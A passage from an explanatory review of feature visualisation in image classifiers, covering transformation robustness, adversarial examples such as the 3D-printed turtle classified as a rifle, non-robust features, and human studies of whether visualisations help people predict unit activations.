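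An experimenter can check this by keeping the network and the unit the same and changing the outside information, such as by using different reference photographs or another diffusion model. Details that change as a result probably came from the outside information. The experimenter can also keep the same photographs and replace the trained network with an untrained copy. If the mushroom still has its stem, what the network learned in training was not needed to produce the stem.

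## Why surviving transformation is neither necessary nor sufficient

A unit does not necessarily detect fur in ordinary photographs just because people recognise fur in its visualisation and the image kept the unit active while the program randomly shifted, rotated and resized it. Researchers often write as if this inference were safe. *Feature Visualization* describes high-frequency patterns as a kind of cheating that does not occur in real life, and *SALVE* describes random transformations as a way to encourage "semantically meaningful patterns".

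There is evidence that an image can survive transformation and be recognisable without showing a genuine feature, and that some genuine features do not produce such images. These two properties therefore seem neither sufficient nor necessary for showing a genuine feature, although there is also evidence in favour of inferring one from them.

### The best case for the inference

A unit that detects wheels has to tolerate the shifts, tilts and changes of size that occur in photographs, whereas a checkerboard pattern depends on exact alignment with the network's strides. Small transformations should therefore usually preserve patterns the network learned from photographs and disrupt artefacts of the pixel grid.

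Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related prediction in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They altered test images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, until a classifier gave each image a randomly chosen wrong label. This was the only requirement for one set of images. For a second set, the alteration had to fool one network while other copies of it, trained from different random starting weights, still gave the original label. An alteration that fools only one of these networks probably exploits an accident of its weights rather than a pattern in the training data.

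They then randomly cropped, mirrored, slightly rotated and recoloured the images, as they had done when training the network. Images with the ordinary alterations kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Those with the network-specific alterations kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to their original label 85.7% of the time. This is good evidence that surviving transformation tends to be associated with patterns in the data.

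However, the network had learned to tolerate exactly these transformations, and Crawford and colleagues note that such a test depends heavily on how strong the transformations are. Also, unlike in feature visualisation, nobody had optimised the images to survive. Survival is weaker evidence when an optimiser targets it directly. If an optimiser could make accidental patterns survive 90% of the time, survival would favour a pattern in the data over an accidental one by only 95.1 to 90. Crawford and colleagues did not test whether an optimiser can do this.

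Their results also show that an alteration can survive transformation without being recognisable to people. The ordinary alterations survived, but a person would still see the original object in the images, not the one named by the wrong label.

### A turtle that a network classifies as a rifle

Athalye and colleagues did optimise for survival. They started from a real image or object *x* and looked for an altered version *x′* that a classifier would assign to a randomly chosen target class from many viewpoints:

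$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_T\big[\log p(T(x')) - \lambda\, d(T(x'), T(x))\big].$$

Here *p* is the probability of the target class and *d* is the colour difference between the altered and original versions after the same transformation. The first term is the same average as in transformation robustness, except that it uses a log probability instead of an activation. The second term keeps the altered object looking like the original.

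The classifier was InceptionV3. For flat images, the transformations included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, scaling by 0.9 to 1.4, shifts to any position within the frame, changes in brightness and added noise. These ranges are much wider than those in the 2017 recipe. For three-dimensional objects, the program adjusted the surface colours and rendered the object from any angle. Athalye and colleagues also printed two of the objects and photographed each 100 times.

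| Test | Target class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, 1,000 random transformations each | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 simulated objects, 100 random views each | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 59% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of the turtle and the baseball every time. Results for simulated objects varied widely (standard deviation 21.7 percentage points), and two printed objects are too few to estimate a general success rate. But one object that is reliably misclassified from many angles is enough for a counterexample.

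If the "rifle" output is the unit under study, the altered turtle meets both conditions of the inference. It activates the unit under a wide range of transformations, and people recognise what it shows. Yet the turtle they recognise is not what raises the rifle score, since an unaltered turtle does not raise it. The mismatch is obvious here because the output has a class name, but an inner channel has no name to compare with the picture. If the altered turtle strongly activated such a channel from every side, a viewer might well conclude that the channel detects turtles.

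The analogy with feature visualisation is limited because Athalye and colleagues began with a turtle and penalised visible changes to it. A visualisation usually begins with noise, which the optimiser is free to change completely, so anything recognisable in the result must come from something other than the starting image, and the network is an obvious candidate. Athalye and colleagues also report that a wider range of transformations generally requires larger changes to the object, and that some of their changes were noticeable. Without the penalty, the optimiser might have drawn visible parts of a rifle. The experiment therefore shows that a recognisable image that survives transformation can mislead, but not how often images optimised from noise do so.

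The turtle analogy is closer when a strong constraint, such as reference photographs or a diffusion model, supplies the recognisable content. The constraint can add an object that people recognise, which corresponds to the turtle, while a less visible pattern activates the unit. Small shifts and rotations do not supply objects, so this error is less likely when they are the only constraint.

However, a pattern doesn't have to start from a real object to survive transformation. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020), a review of research on adversarial examples, notes that removing noise or rotating the image defeated some early attacks, which altered photographs slightly, but was less effective against nonsense images and meaningless patches added to photographs. Both can contain large changes, so unreadable patterns can sometimes survive transformation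 even when they aren't required to be faint.

It is also unclear what activated the rifle output. When the classifier did not choose "rifle" for the turtle, its next most common answers were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle". It often labelled the altered baseball "coffee" or "bakery" instead of "espresso". An arbitrary trick that worked for one output would probably not produce related classes. The pattern on the shell may contain, in a form people cannot see, something the network also uses to recognise weapons in photographs.

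### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether patterns of this kind occur in ordinary photographs. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0.$$

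A useful feature is robust if it still tends to agree after an adversary has made the worst small change δ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

Suppose a feature's average agreement with the label is 0.5. If the worst small changes lower the average by 0.1, it stays positive at 0.4 and the feature is robust. If they lower it by 0.8, it becomes −0.3, so the feature is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both kinds of feature.

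"Robust" here means resistant to small changes in pixel values, which is different from tolerating a shift or rotation. For example, shifting one-pixel stripes by just one pixel changes every pixel by far more than Ilyas and colleagues allowed.

To isolate non-robust features, they altered each training image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to a different, target class, then relabelled it as that class. A photograph of a dog that the classifier now classified as a cat was labelled "cat", although people would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

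In one version, they chose the target class at random, so the visible object was almost useless for predicting the label. In the other, they gave every image of a given class the same wrong label. If all dog images were labelled "cat", a network that learned from the visible shapes would call real dogs cats.

The table shows accuracy on ordinary test photographs. Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. The last column comes from Crawford and colleagues, who repeated the experiment and added the alterations that fool only one network.

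| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10, repeated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Altered, random wrong label | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Altered, same wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |
| Altered to fool one network, random wrong label | n/a | n/a | 11.3% |
| Altered to fool one network, same wrong label for each class | n/a | n/a | 7.8% |

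The networks learned to classify real photographs by training on images that look mislabelled to people. The result with a fixed wrong label is more convincing, despite its lower accuracy, because learning any visible shapes would have made the network less accurate on real photographs. The accuracies in the last two rows are close to chance, so some adversarial alterations contain no useful information, as Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged.

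Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-label version on five sets of small medical images. Accuracy was well above chance on all five. On one set of tissue images, for example, it was 59.2%, where guessing would give 11%.

Buckner describes Eric Wallace's objection that the experiment only passes knowledge from one network to another. The first network had trained on correctly labelled photographs, and its alterations carried some of that knowledge into the new training set. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but replied that non-robust features were the only knowledge the alterations could carry. Their reply seems right for visualisation, because the second network could classify ordinary photographs only if the patterns occurred in them.

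*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether patterns that help only one kind of training are real features. According to a summary in *Natural Jammers* (2026), it concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts that are useful when networks learn from labels but not under other kinds of training. This would matter more for a claim about the photographs themselves than for a claim about a particular network. If a classifier relies on a shortcut when it processes natural images, a faithful visualisation should show the shortcut.

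The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues does not measure how heavily the original classifier relied on such patterns. *Natural Jammers* gives more direct evidence. It identifies unaltered test images on which networks trained to resist adversarial examples do better than standard networks, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the standard networks. If that is right, patterns that people cannot see affect standard networks' answers even on unaltered images.

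### Genuine features that transformations can remove

Ilyas and colleagues show that a useful pattern need not be recognisable, which is a separate question from whether it must survive transformation. Crawford and colleagues' ordinary alterations mostly survived crops and small rotations, so mild transformations probably leave many invisible patterns in place. A visualisation may therefore contain a visible object and an unreadable texture that also helps activate the unit. A viewer who dismisses the texture as noise could be ignoring part of what the unit detects.

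Stronger processing can remove such patterns. Mouton and colleagues tested their networks on images with changed contrast, added noise, blurring, compression and other damage. On most of the five sets, accuracy based on non-robust features alone fell to slightly above chance. They report averages over all kinds of damage, so the effect of blurring alone is unknown. But some visualisation methods add noise, and rotation usually blends neighbouring pixels, so either could suppress a fine pattern that the network uses on clean images. Strong rotation can also erase a unit's preference for horizontal edges from the visualisation.

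Ilyas and colleagues argue from their results that adding assumptions about natural images to a visualisation hides features that are meaningful to the network, and that explanations of a standard network cannot be both faithful and fully readable to people. The first claim applies better to smoothness penalties and learned priors than to small shifts, since many of the invisible patterns survive small shifts.

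The second claim may also be too strong if readable and unreadable features overlap. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of things that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A recognisable picture would then often point to the right part of the image but could still lead to the wrong description. A viewer who sees a nose might conclude that the unit detects noses, when it responds to a fine texture that noses usually have and other objects could share.

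Crawford and colleagues found some support for this overlap. They made a set of training images intended to contain only the robust features of a network that resists adversarial examples. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these images was much easier to fool than the original, with 2.0% accuracy at one strength of attack compared with 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks seemed to use non-robust features. They conclude that the training images alone do not determine which features a network learns. Similarly, we can't tell from a clear picture of a nose which aspect of the nose a unit uses.

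### Networks that give recognisable images without transformations

Random transformations are not necessary for a readable picture. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) describes networks that produce readable pictures without them after adversarial training. This kind of training repeatedly finds the worst small change to each training image and teaches the network to classify the changed image correctly.

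The researchers trained one ResNet-50 adversarially and another in the standard way. For each network, they adjusted starting images to maximise the activation of individual neurons in the layer just before the class outputs, without random transformations or a penalty for unnatural images. The standard network gave patterns that meant little to people and often still resembled the starting image, while the adversarially trained network gave recognisable content, such as stripes and red limbs. In the adversarially trained network, a given neuron produced the same concept from different starting images, including noise, and the concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most.

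The last finding matters because the photographs are evidence independent of the optimisation. But the published comparison with photographs covers only a few neurons, and Engstrom and colleagues judged the match by eye.

Architecture alone cannot explain the noise in standard networks, because both networks in the experiment had the same strides and pooling layers, yet only the standard one gave unreadable images. Training must also affect the noise, either because the standard network learns fine patterns or because adversarial training weakens the response to patterns that the architecture would otherwise amplify.

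Engstrom and colleagues also visualised a standard network, VGG16, with jitter and random rotation. The images looked better than those made without constraints but were still much harder to interpret than those from the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Because the two networks have different designs, the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. Still, random transformations evidently did not reveal clear concepts in VGG16.

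Engstrom and colleagues avoid having to separate the network's contribution from a constraint's by training the network adversarially. Their pictures therefore explain that network and not the standard one, which can differ considerably. In Mouton and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the tissue images from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% when the images were damaged. An experimenter who has to explain a standard network therefore can't just train a more readable one and explain that instead.

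Readability has limits even in adversarially trained networks. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) started with an image that strongly activates a unit and searched for very different images that keep the unit's activation as close as possible to its original level. They measured the difference between images in pixels or in the activations of a middle or deep layer. They worked mainly with the class outputs of ResNet-50 and checked whether people and other networks could still name the class.

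When the change in pixels was maximised, images from the adversarially trained network were easier to recognise than those from the standard one. When the change in deeper layers' activations was maximised instead, images from the adversarially trained network became harder to recognise and those from the standard network became easier. The advantage that Engstrom and colleagues reported therefore shrinks in the deeper layers. A generator trained on natural images produced all the pictures, which probably made them more recognisable than unconstrained ones.

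Tausani and colleagues also found that units tolerate much more than shifts, rotations and changes of size. The images they found differed more from the original, pixel by pixel, than images transformed in these ways, yet they preserved the unit's response better. Some differed in brightness and contrast, others in texture or pose. An image that survives small rotations has therefore been tested on only a small part of what the unit tolerates. If the unit also responds to a different texture or pose, a single image will make it look more specific than it is.

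### Real patterns and artefacts

The studies of non-robust features do not settle whether a pattern that predicts the label but that people cannot read is a real property of the objects or a product of the network's own processing. Buckner argues that researchers have too often treated such patterns as either signal or random noise, when some may be artefacts, which in Buckner's sense are systematic patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world.

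A pattern can be useful for prediction without being a real property of what someone is looking at. Lens flare, for example, reliably indicates where a light source is, but its shape comes from the lens, not the scene. Buckner also describes having visual migraines during a stay in Germany, but only while cycling through a particular forest, probably because sunlight flickered through the trees. The jagged shapes Buckner saw were perfect evidence of being in that forest, but they were not part of it.

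The opposite mistake is to dismiss a pattern because people cannot perceive it. Some birds have a fourth type of colour-detecting cell and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks plain to most humans. Those contrasts are real and may explain why a mating display works. A network might likewise respond to real differences that people cannot see.

Whether something counts as an artefact can also depend on what it is used for. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up waves. Near a sudden jump in the signal, the sum overshoots the true value, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. This effect, called the Gibbs phenomenon, is useful for timing heartbeats because it marks the jump, but it could cause serious errors if someone used the overshoot to measure the heart's voltage and set a pacemaker.

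Feature visualisation aims to explain the network, so Buckner's distinction needs care here. If processing inside the network creates a pattern that raises a unit's activation on ordinary photographs, the pattern is a genuine feature of the network, even if it is an artefact as a description of the world. A checkerboard that appears only when an optimiser searches for extreme images is an artefact as a description of both the network and the world. A picture that survives transformation could show either kind of pattern.

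Buckner suggests several ways to tell real patterns from artefacts. One is to work out which designs and settings produce which patterns, as researchers did when they traced checkerboards to uneven strides. Another is triangulation, or asking the same question with methods that have different weaknesses. If the same feature appears in networks with different designs, it is less likely to be an artefact of one design. But researchers need to know what might cause a pattern before they can decide what to vary. Ten networks with the same stride could all produce the same checkerboard, so their agreement would be little evidence that the pattern is real.

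A third suggestion is to intervene by changing a suspected pattern in real photographs and checking whether the unit's activation changes. Similarly, treating Buckner's migraine would have left the forest unchanged, which shows that the jagged shapes were not part of it.

### Using readable pictures as hypotheses

Triangulation works poorly if researchers have tuned all their methods towards the same kind of result. In an essay for Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project on making AI understandable, Crook argues that feature visualisation has this problem. The program adjusts pixels to raise a unit's activation. Researchers try different penalties, transformations and settings for the program, and tend to keep those that produce more intelligible pictures.

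Crook compares this to the distinction in psychology between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. In a confirmatory study, researchers choose their analysis before they see the results. If they instead try many analyses and report the one with a striking result, that result may be due to chance. In feature visualisation, the network corresponds to the data, the visualisation program to the analysis, and the feeling that a picture makes sense to the threshold for statistical significance.

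Suppose a unit has no recognisable feature, but each setting has an independent 5% chance of producing a picture that happens to look like something. An experimenter who tries 20 settings then has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of finding at least one such picture. The real chances are unknown, and similar settings do not give independent results, but a recognisable picture chosen from many attempts is weaker evidence of a real feature than one from a single attempt planned in advance.

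Crook concludes that readable pictures cannot confirm that networks learn features people can understand, since researchers designed the method to produce readable pictures. The pictures also cannot confirm an intuitive guess about what a particular unit does. At most, they show the most intelligible side of a unit's contribution. Citing Ilyas and colleagues, Crook adds that researchers should not assume natural images lack high-frequency patterns.

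Szokalski and Modrzejewski's results for a single feature support this concern. They found that strong transformations usually washed out a picture's structure, but this feature's clear, cable-like shape appeared only under strong ones. They suggest that changing the strength can reveal a different aspect of a feature. An experimenter who saw only the cable, or only the muddy texture produced by mild settings, would have had no sign that the other picture existed.

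The argument applies less strongly when researchers settle on a recipe and then use it unchanged on new networks. The recipe can then fail, as the 2017 recipe does on many recent classifiers, so success is at least mildly informative. But success shows only that the recipe finds readable images for the units tested, not that the readable part is what activates them on photographs.

Crook does not think researchers should give up feature visualisation. When nobody has a clear hypothesis about a unit, exploration is a necessary first step, and a picture can suggest a hypothesis specific enough to test. *Feature Visualization* gives an example from a channel in the middle of InceptionV1. A single optimised image showed two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images at once, adding a term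 to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward-curving edges.

The new images suggested that the channel responds mainly to fur texture, so Olah and colleagues checked this against real photographs. Most of the photographs that strongly activated the channel fitted the new hypothesis. One showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur, which could easily activate a detector of fur-like texture but should not activate a detector of dogs' heads. The check is informal, because the photographs were not chosen to separate texture from colour, but it could have contradicted the hypothesis. The first image had looked just as convincing as the new ones, but it had wrongly suggested that the channel detects dogs' heads.

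## Testing whether people can predict a unit's behaviour from its picture

Someone who thinks the fur channel detects dogs' heads will make a wrong prediction about the spoon. Researchers therefore test whether a visualisation helps people understand a unit by showing them new photographs and asking which ones activate it. In these experiments, feature visualisations improved people's predictions, but usually no more than ordinary photographs did, and often less.

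### Why prediction is a harder test than naming

A name describes what a person sees in an image, which may not be what activates the unit, as with the turtle that a network classifies as a rifle. Inner units also have no established correct names to compare answers with, whereas an experimenter can check a prediction about a photograph by running the photograph through the network.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the improvement it makes to such predictions:

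$$U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation}).$$

The second term matters because people can sometimes answer well from the photographs alone, as the control group did in the MACO pilot.

An experiment can include both naming and prediction. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants looked at five images that strongly activated a sparse-autoencoder feature and wrote down what they thought it responded to. They then predicted whether its activation on other images would be low, medium or high. The study covered only two features, one for leafless branches and one for water, but took participants 25 minutes on average. Choosing between two images is quicker, so researchers can test many more units that way.

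### The forced-choice design

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used such a choice to test channels of InceptionV1. A trial works as follows:

1. The experimenter picks a channel and averages its activation over all positions, so that each photograph gets one number.
2. A program ranks the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set by this number.
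3. The screen shows nine reference images that strongly activate the channel on the right, and nine from the opposite extreme on the left. In the synthetic condition, both sets come from optimisation, which raises the activation for one set and lowers it for the other. In the natural condition, both sets are photographs.
4. Two new photographs, called queries, appear in the centre. One comes from near the top of the ranking and the other from the bottom.
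5. The participant chooses the query that activates the channel more, by clicking a number from 1 to 3 that also records confidence.
6. The screen shows the correct answer.

In one trial, the strongly activating query was a photograph of a frog. The synthetic images on the right contained eyes and earthy colours, while those on the left contained eyes and limb-like shapes. A frog has all of these, so a participant had to decide which resemblance mattered. For this channel, eight out of ten people answered correctly with synthetic reference images and nine out of ten with reference photographs.

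Someone who guessed would be right half the time. Participants did not have to name the feature and could use any cue they noticed. Afterwards, they mentioned colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations and small objects.

### Synthetic images and photographs as references

Ten people who were familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels from nine layers. Borowski and colleagues chose 36 channels at random and the other nine because their visualisations looked easy to interpret. Each person judged every channel with synthetic references, with natural references and without references.

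Participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic references, 92 ± 2% with photographs, and about 50% without references (margins are two standard errors). If people either know the answer or guess, they knew it in 64% of trials with synthetic references and 84% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

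The second experiment had 23 participants (10 experts and 13 lay people) and used 80 channels from five layers. It varied the number of reference images and whether people saw weakly activating ones. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, later repeated the first experiment online with one channel from each of the nine layers.

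| Experiment | Participants | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, nine strong and nine weak references | 10 experts | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second, nine strong and nine weak references | 10 experts, 13 lay people | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second, one strong reference | 10 experts, 13 lay people | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Online repetition | 260 people, half in each condition | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

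The often-quoted 82% is the highest result for synthetic images, and people did better with photographs every time. Experts did not do significantly better than lay people (*p* = 0.44), so the difficulty of reading synthetic images is not just due to a lack of training.

Borowski and colleagues also asked participants how intuitive the synthetic images seemed as explanations of real photographs. The ratings varied widely and averaged close to neutral, even though all three channels in this part came from a set of easily interpretable ones. Some participants found the synthetic images exhausting to understand, and the researchers were often surprised that people had found the correct answer. Predicting a unit's behaviour and saying what its feature is are evidently separate abilities, and people can succeed at either one while failing at the other.

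### Objections to the comparison

Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references because the queries are photographs too. Suppose a channel responds to feathers. Its natural references and the strongly activating query will probably all show birds, so a participant can match birds without realising that feathers matter. Borowski and colleagues accept that the similarity might help, but reply that an explanation is meant to show how a unit behaves on natural images. This justifies using photographs as queries, but it doesn't show that participants who saw natural references understood what activates the channel.

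Participants can also answer by elimination. If one query clearly resembles the weakly activating references, the other must be correct. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example trial in which the weakly activating references make it easy to conclude that the unit does not detect corn, while the strongly activating ones have no easily described pattern. The paper describes a control experiment that replaces the strongly activating references with images that contain little or no information about the feature. If the task measured only understanding of the feature, people should then score 50%.

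However, elimination cannot fully explain why people did better with photographs. When they saw one strongly activating reference image and no weakly activating ones, they scored 73% if it was a photograph and 65% if it was synthetic.

The synthetic images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the natural references did. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation early to match the photographs' activations, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. The readable synthetic images therefore reflect activations far higher than photographs produce, but participants had to use them to predict responses to photographs.

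### Covering part of a photograph

If feature visualisation separates the cause of a unit's response from things that merely appear with it, and people can understand the resulting images, they should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph will change the response.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this prediction. They took photographs that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and covered part of each with a square 90 pixels wide, about 16% of the image. A program tried every position and kept two copies of each photograph, one with the highest activation and one with the lowest. Participants saw nine reference images and were asked to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Because both copies came from the same photograph, people could no longer answer just by recognising which photograph contained a bird.

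The experiment covered 18 channels, two from each of nine layers. Zimmermann and colleagues tested synthetic references, natural references, a mixture of both, and photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that affects the channel most. Each of the five conditions had 50 online participants. The two lead researchers also completed all the trials as a benchmark for people who know the task well.

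| References | Online participants | Lead researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| Natural | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| Synthetic and natural | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
| Blurred except for one patch | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

Synthetic images improved accuracy by seven percentage points compared with no reference images, a small but statistically significant gain. Photographs improved it by the same amount. The gain also looks modest compared with the results of two simple rules that use no information about the channel. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gives 63% correct, and so does always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied patch.

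The result counts against the claim that optimised images help people understand what activates a unit better than photographs do. If photographs mislead people by mixing the cause with its usual surroundings, people who saw photographs should have done worse than people who saw optimised images, but they did not.

Optimisation may still isolate causes. An image could contain the right pattern in a form that people cannot use, and the square may be too large to separate a dog's eye from the face around it. The results for the blurred photographs also suggest that the task itself limits the scores, because people did no better with them even though they drew attention directly to the patch that matters most. Accuracy was close to or just above chance for most channels, but the task was fairly easy for some, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black. People generally did better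 when the difference in activation between the two copies was larger.

Zimmermann and colleagues excluded online participants who failed simple attention checks, and the lead researchers scored only one to six points higher in each condition, so carelessness does not explain the participants' errors. People who saw only synthetic images agreed with one another less than people who saw natural ones. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people pick up the same information from photographs because they are familiar with them.

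### Larger and newer networks

The first two studies used only InceptionV1, which left open whether larger networks are easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so it might be able to give each feature its own unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by running the original task on nine networks, with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and training sets of about one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of those answers passed all quality checks.

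With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network, and no newer network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Synthetic images helped less than photographs on every network where the researchers tested both. They did not test synthetic images for vision transformers because the usual method did not produce coherent ones.

The comparison between networks is less reliable for synthetic images than for photographs, because researchers had tuned the recipe for making synthetic images mainly on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues compensated by adjusting the number of steps and the strength of a term that makes the nine images differ. They did not adjust the transformations, although Fel and colleagues report that deeper networks need more and larger ones. An unsuitable recipe may therefore explain some of the difficulty with newer networks.

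They then made the task slightly harder for two networks. The usual queries come from the extreme ends of the ranking, but the new strong queries came from the 99th percentile, so about one photograph in a hundred activated the unit more. These queries still activated the unit strongly, and activations taper off smoothly with no sign of a separate group at the top. Even so, accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images. A person may be able to recognise the few photographs that activate a unit most and still have little idea how it responds to the rest.

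When participants used photographs, their confident answers were correct more often than their unconfident ones for almost all of the networks, but when they used synthetic images, this was true for at most two. An experimenter therefore has little reason to trust the feeling that a synthetic image makes sense.

### Replacing participants with an image-similarity model

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly seven thousand units of InceptionV1 with people would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images are.

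Let *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating references, and *s*(*q*, *E*) the average similarity between a query *q* and a set of references. For each query, the program calculates how much closer it is to the strong references than to the weak ones:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^{+}) - s(q, E^{-}).$$

If *q*⁺ is the strongly activating query and *q*⁻ the weakly activating one, the estimated probability of a correct answer is

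$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^{+}) - \Delta(q^{-})]\big).$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at zero. The constant α controls how quickly the probability moves away from 0.5. Suppose the strong query has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.4 to the weak ones, while the weak query has an average similarity of 0.3 to the strong references and 0.5 to the weak ones. The two differences are 0.2 and −0.2, so the bracket equals 0.4 and the program favours the correct answer. The unit's machine interpretability score is the average of *p* over 20 such trials.

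When photographs served as references, the scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy for individual units. Because the human results are noisy, even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82. For averages over whole networks, the correlation was 0.98.

The researchers also used the score to predict which untested units would be easiest and hardest, selecting 42 of each in each of two networks, and then recruited 236 people to test the predictions. As predicted, people did better on the easy units than on randomly chosen ones, and worse on the hard units. This is stronger evidence than the correlation with existing data, because the new answers could have contradicted the predictions.

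Zimmermann and colleagues then applied the measure to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 scored highest, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores. The average score of one ResNet-50 rose steeply during the first pass through the training data and then declined. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces many of them with more complex ones.

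The untrained network scored above chance. Many of its units seemed to depend heavily on colour, which is easy to match between images. Random weights can make a unit predictable, so a score above 50% is not enough to show that the unit has learned a feature.

*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) uses an untrained network as a control in a related test with people. Participants see a group of images from one end of a channel's range and choose which of two other groups comes from the same end. The experiment has 100 trials on 50 channels for each of four versions of a network, one of them untrained. A similar control for feature visualisations would measure how much people can predict from patterns that require no learning.

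### The missing test of transformations

None of these experiments varied transformation robustness alone. Borowski and colleagues made their synthetic images with Lucid and the settings from *Feature Visualization*, and the experiment with covered photographs followed the same procedure. The human studies of MACO, described again in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), and of *VITAL* compare whole methods. The results therefore apply to each method as a whole, including the use of waves instead of pixels, the colour coordinates and the transformations. When people see several synthetic images, the method also includes the term that makes those images differ. Borowski and colleagues suspect that this term, along with settings not tailored to each layer, made some images of early layers less clear.

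The nearest evidence comes from the study of nine networks, which included an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Synthetic images from this network helped people significantly more than those from the ordinary ResNet-50, though still much less than photographs did. This fits the idea that noise makes visualisations less useful. But adversarial training also changes what a network learns, so the features themselves may have been easier to recognise.

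A direct test would make two sets of images from the same network, units and starting noise, one with transformations and one without. Two groups of people would each see one set, a third group would see no reference images, and all three would be tested on the same query photographs. The experimenter should run the comparison with plain pixels and again with Fourier parameterisation, because the latter already removes some noise. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that about 84 units with 30 answers each should be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points between two networks.

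The test would also need to account for differences in activation. In the Lucid tutorial, an image made without transformations activated its channel about twice as strongly as one made with the default settings. Stopping the run without transformations early would equalise the activations but might leave its image unfinished, as happened when Borowski and colleagues matched synthetic images to photographs this way. It would be better to run both to completion and report the activations alongside people's accuracy.

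The machine score could give a quick first comparison. It also works with feature visualisations as references, where its average for each network correlated at 0.95 with human accuracy. However, those visualisations were made with the usual recipe, and DreamSim's similarity scores may not match human judgements of noisy images made without transformations. The experimenter would first have to check the score against human answers for those images.

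## Testing whether the network treats the picture like a natural image

People's predictions of a unit's behaviour depend partly on how well they read its picture. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a check that needs no participants and compares the activations a visualisation produces in every layer of a network with those photographs produce. If a visualisation of the "cat" output explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in the layers before that output as a photograph of a cat does. On InceptionV1, visualisations made with random transformations failed this check in most layers.

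### The layer-similarity check

Geirhos and colleagues tested class outputs, because the class label settles what each of these units should respond to. The check works as follows:

1. Make several visualisations of one class output.
2. Collect photographs of that class and of other classes, and keep only those that the network classifies correctly.
3. Run every image through the network and record all the activations in each layer.
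4. In each layer, calculate the similarity between two photographs of the same class, between two photographs of different classes, and between a photograph and a visualisation of the same class. Average each kind over many pairs.
5. Place the visualisations on a scale where 0 is the average for different classes and 1 is the average for the same class.

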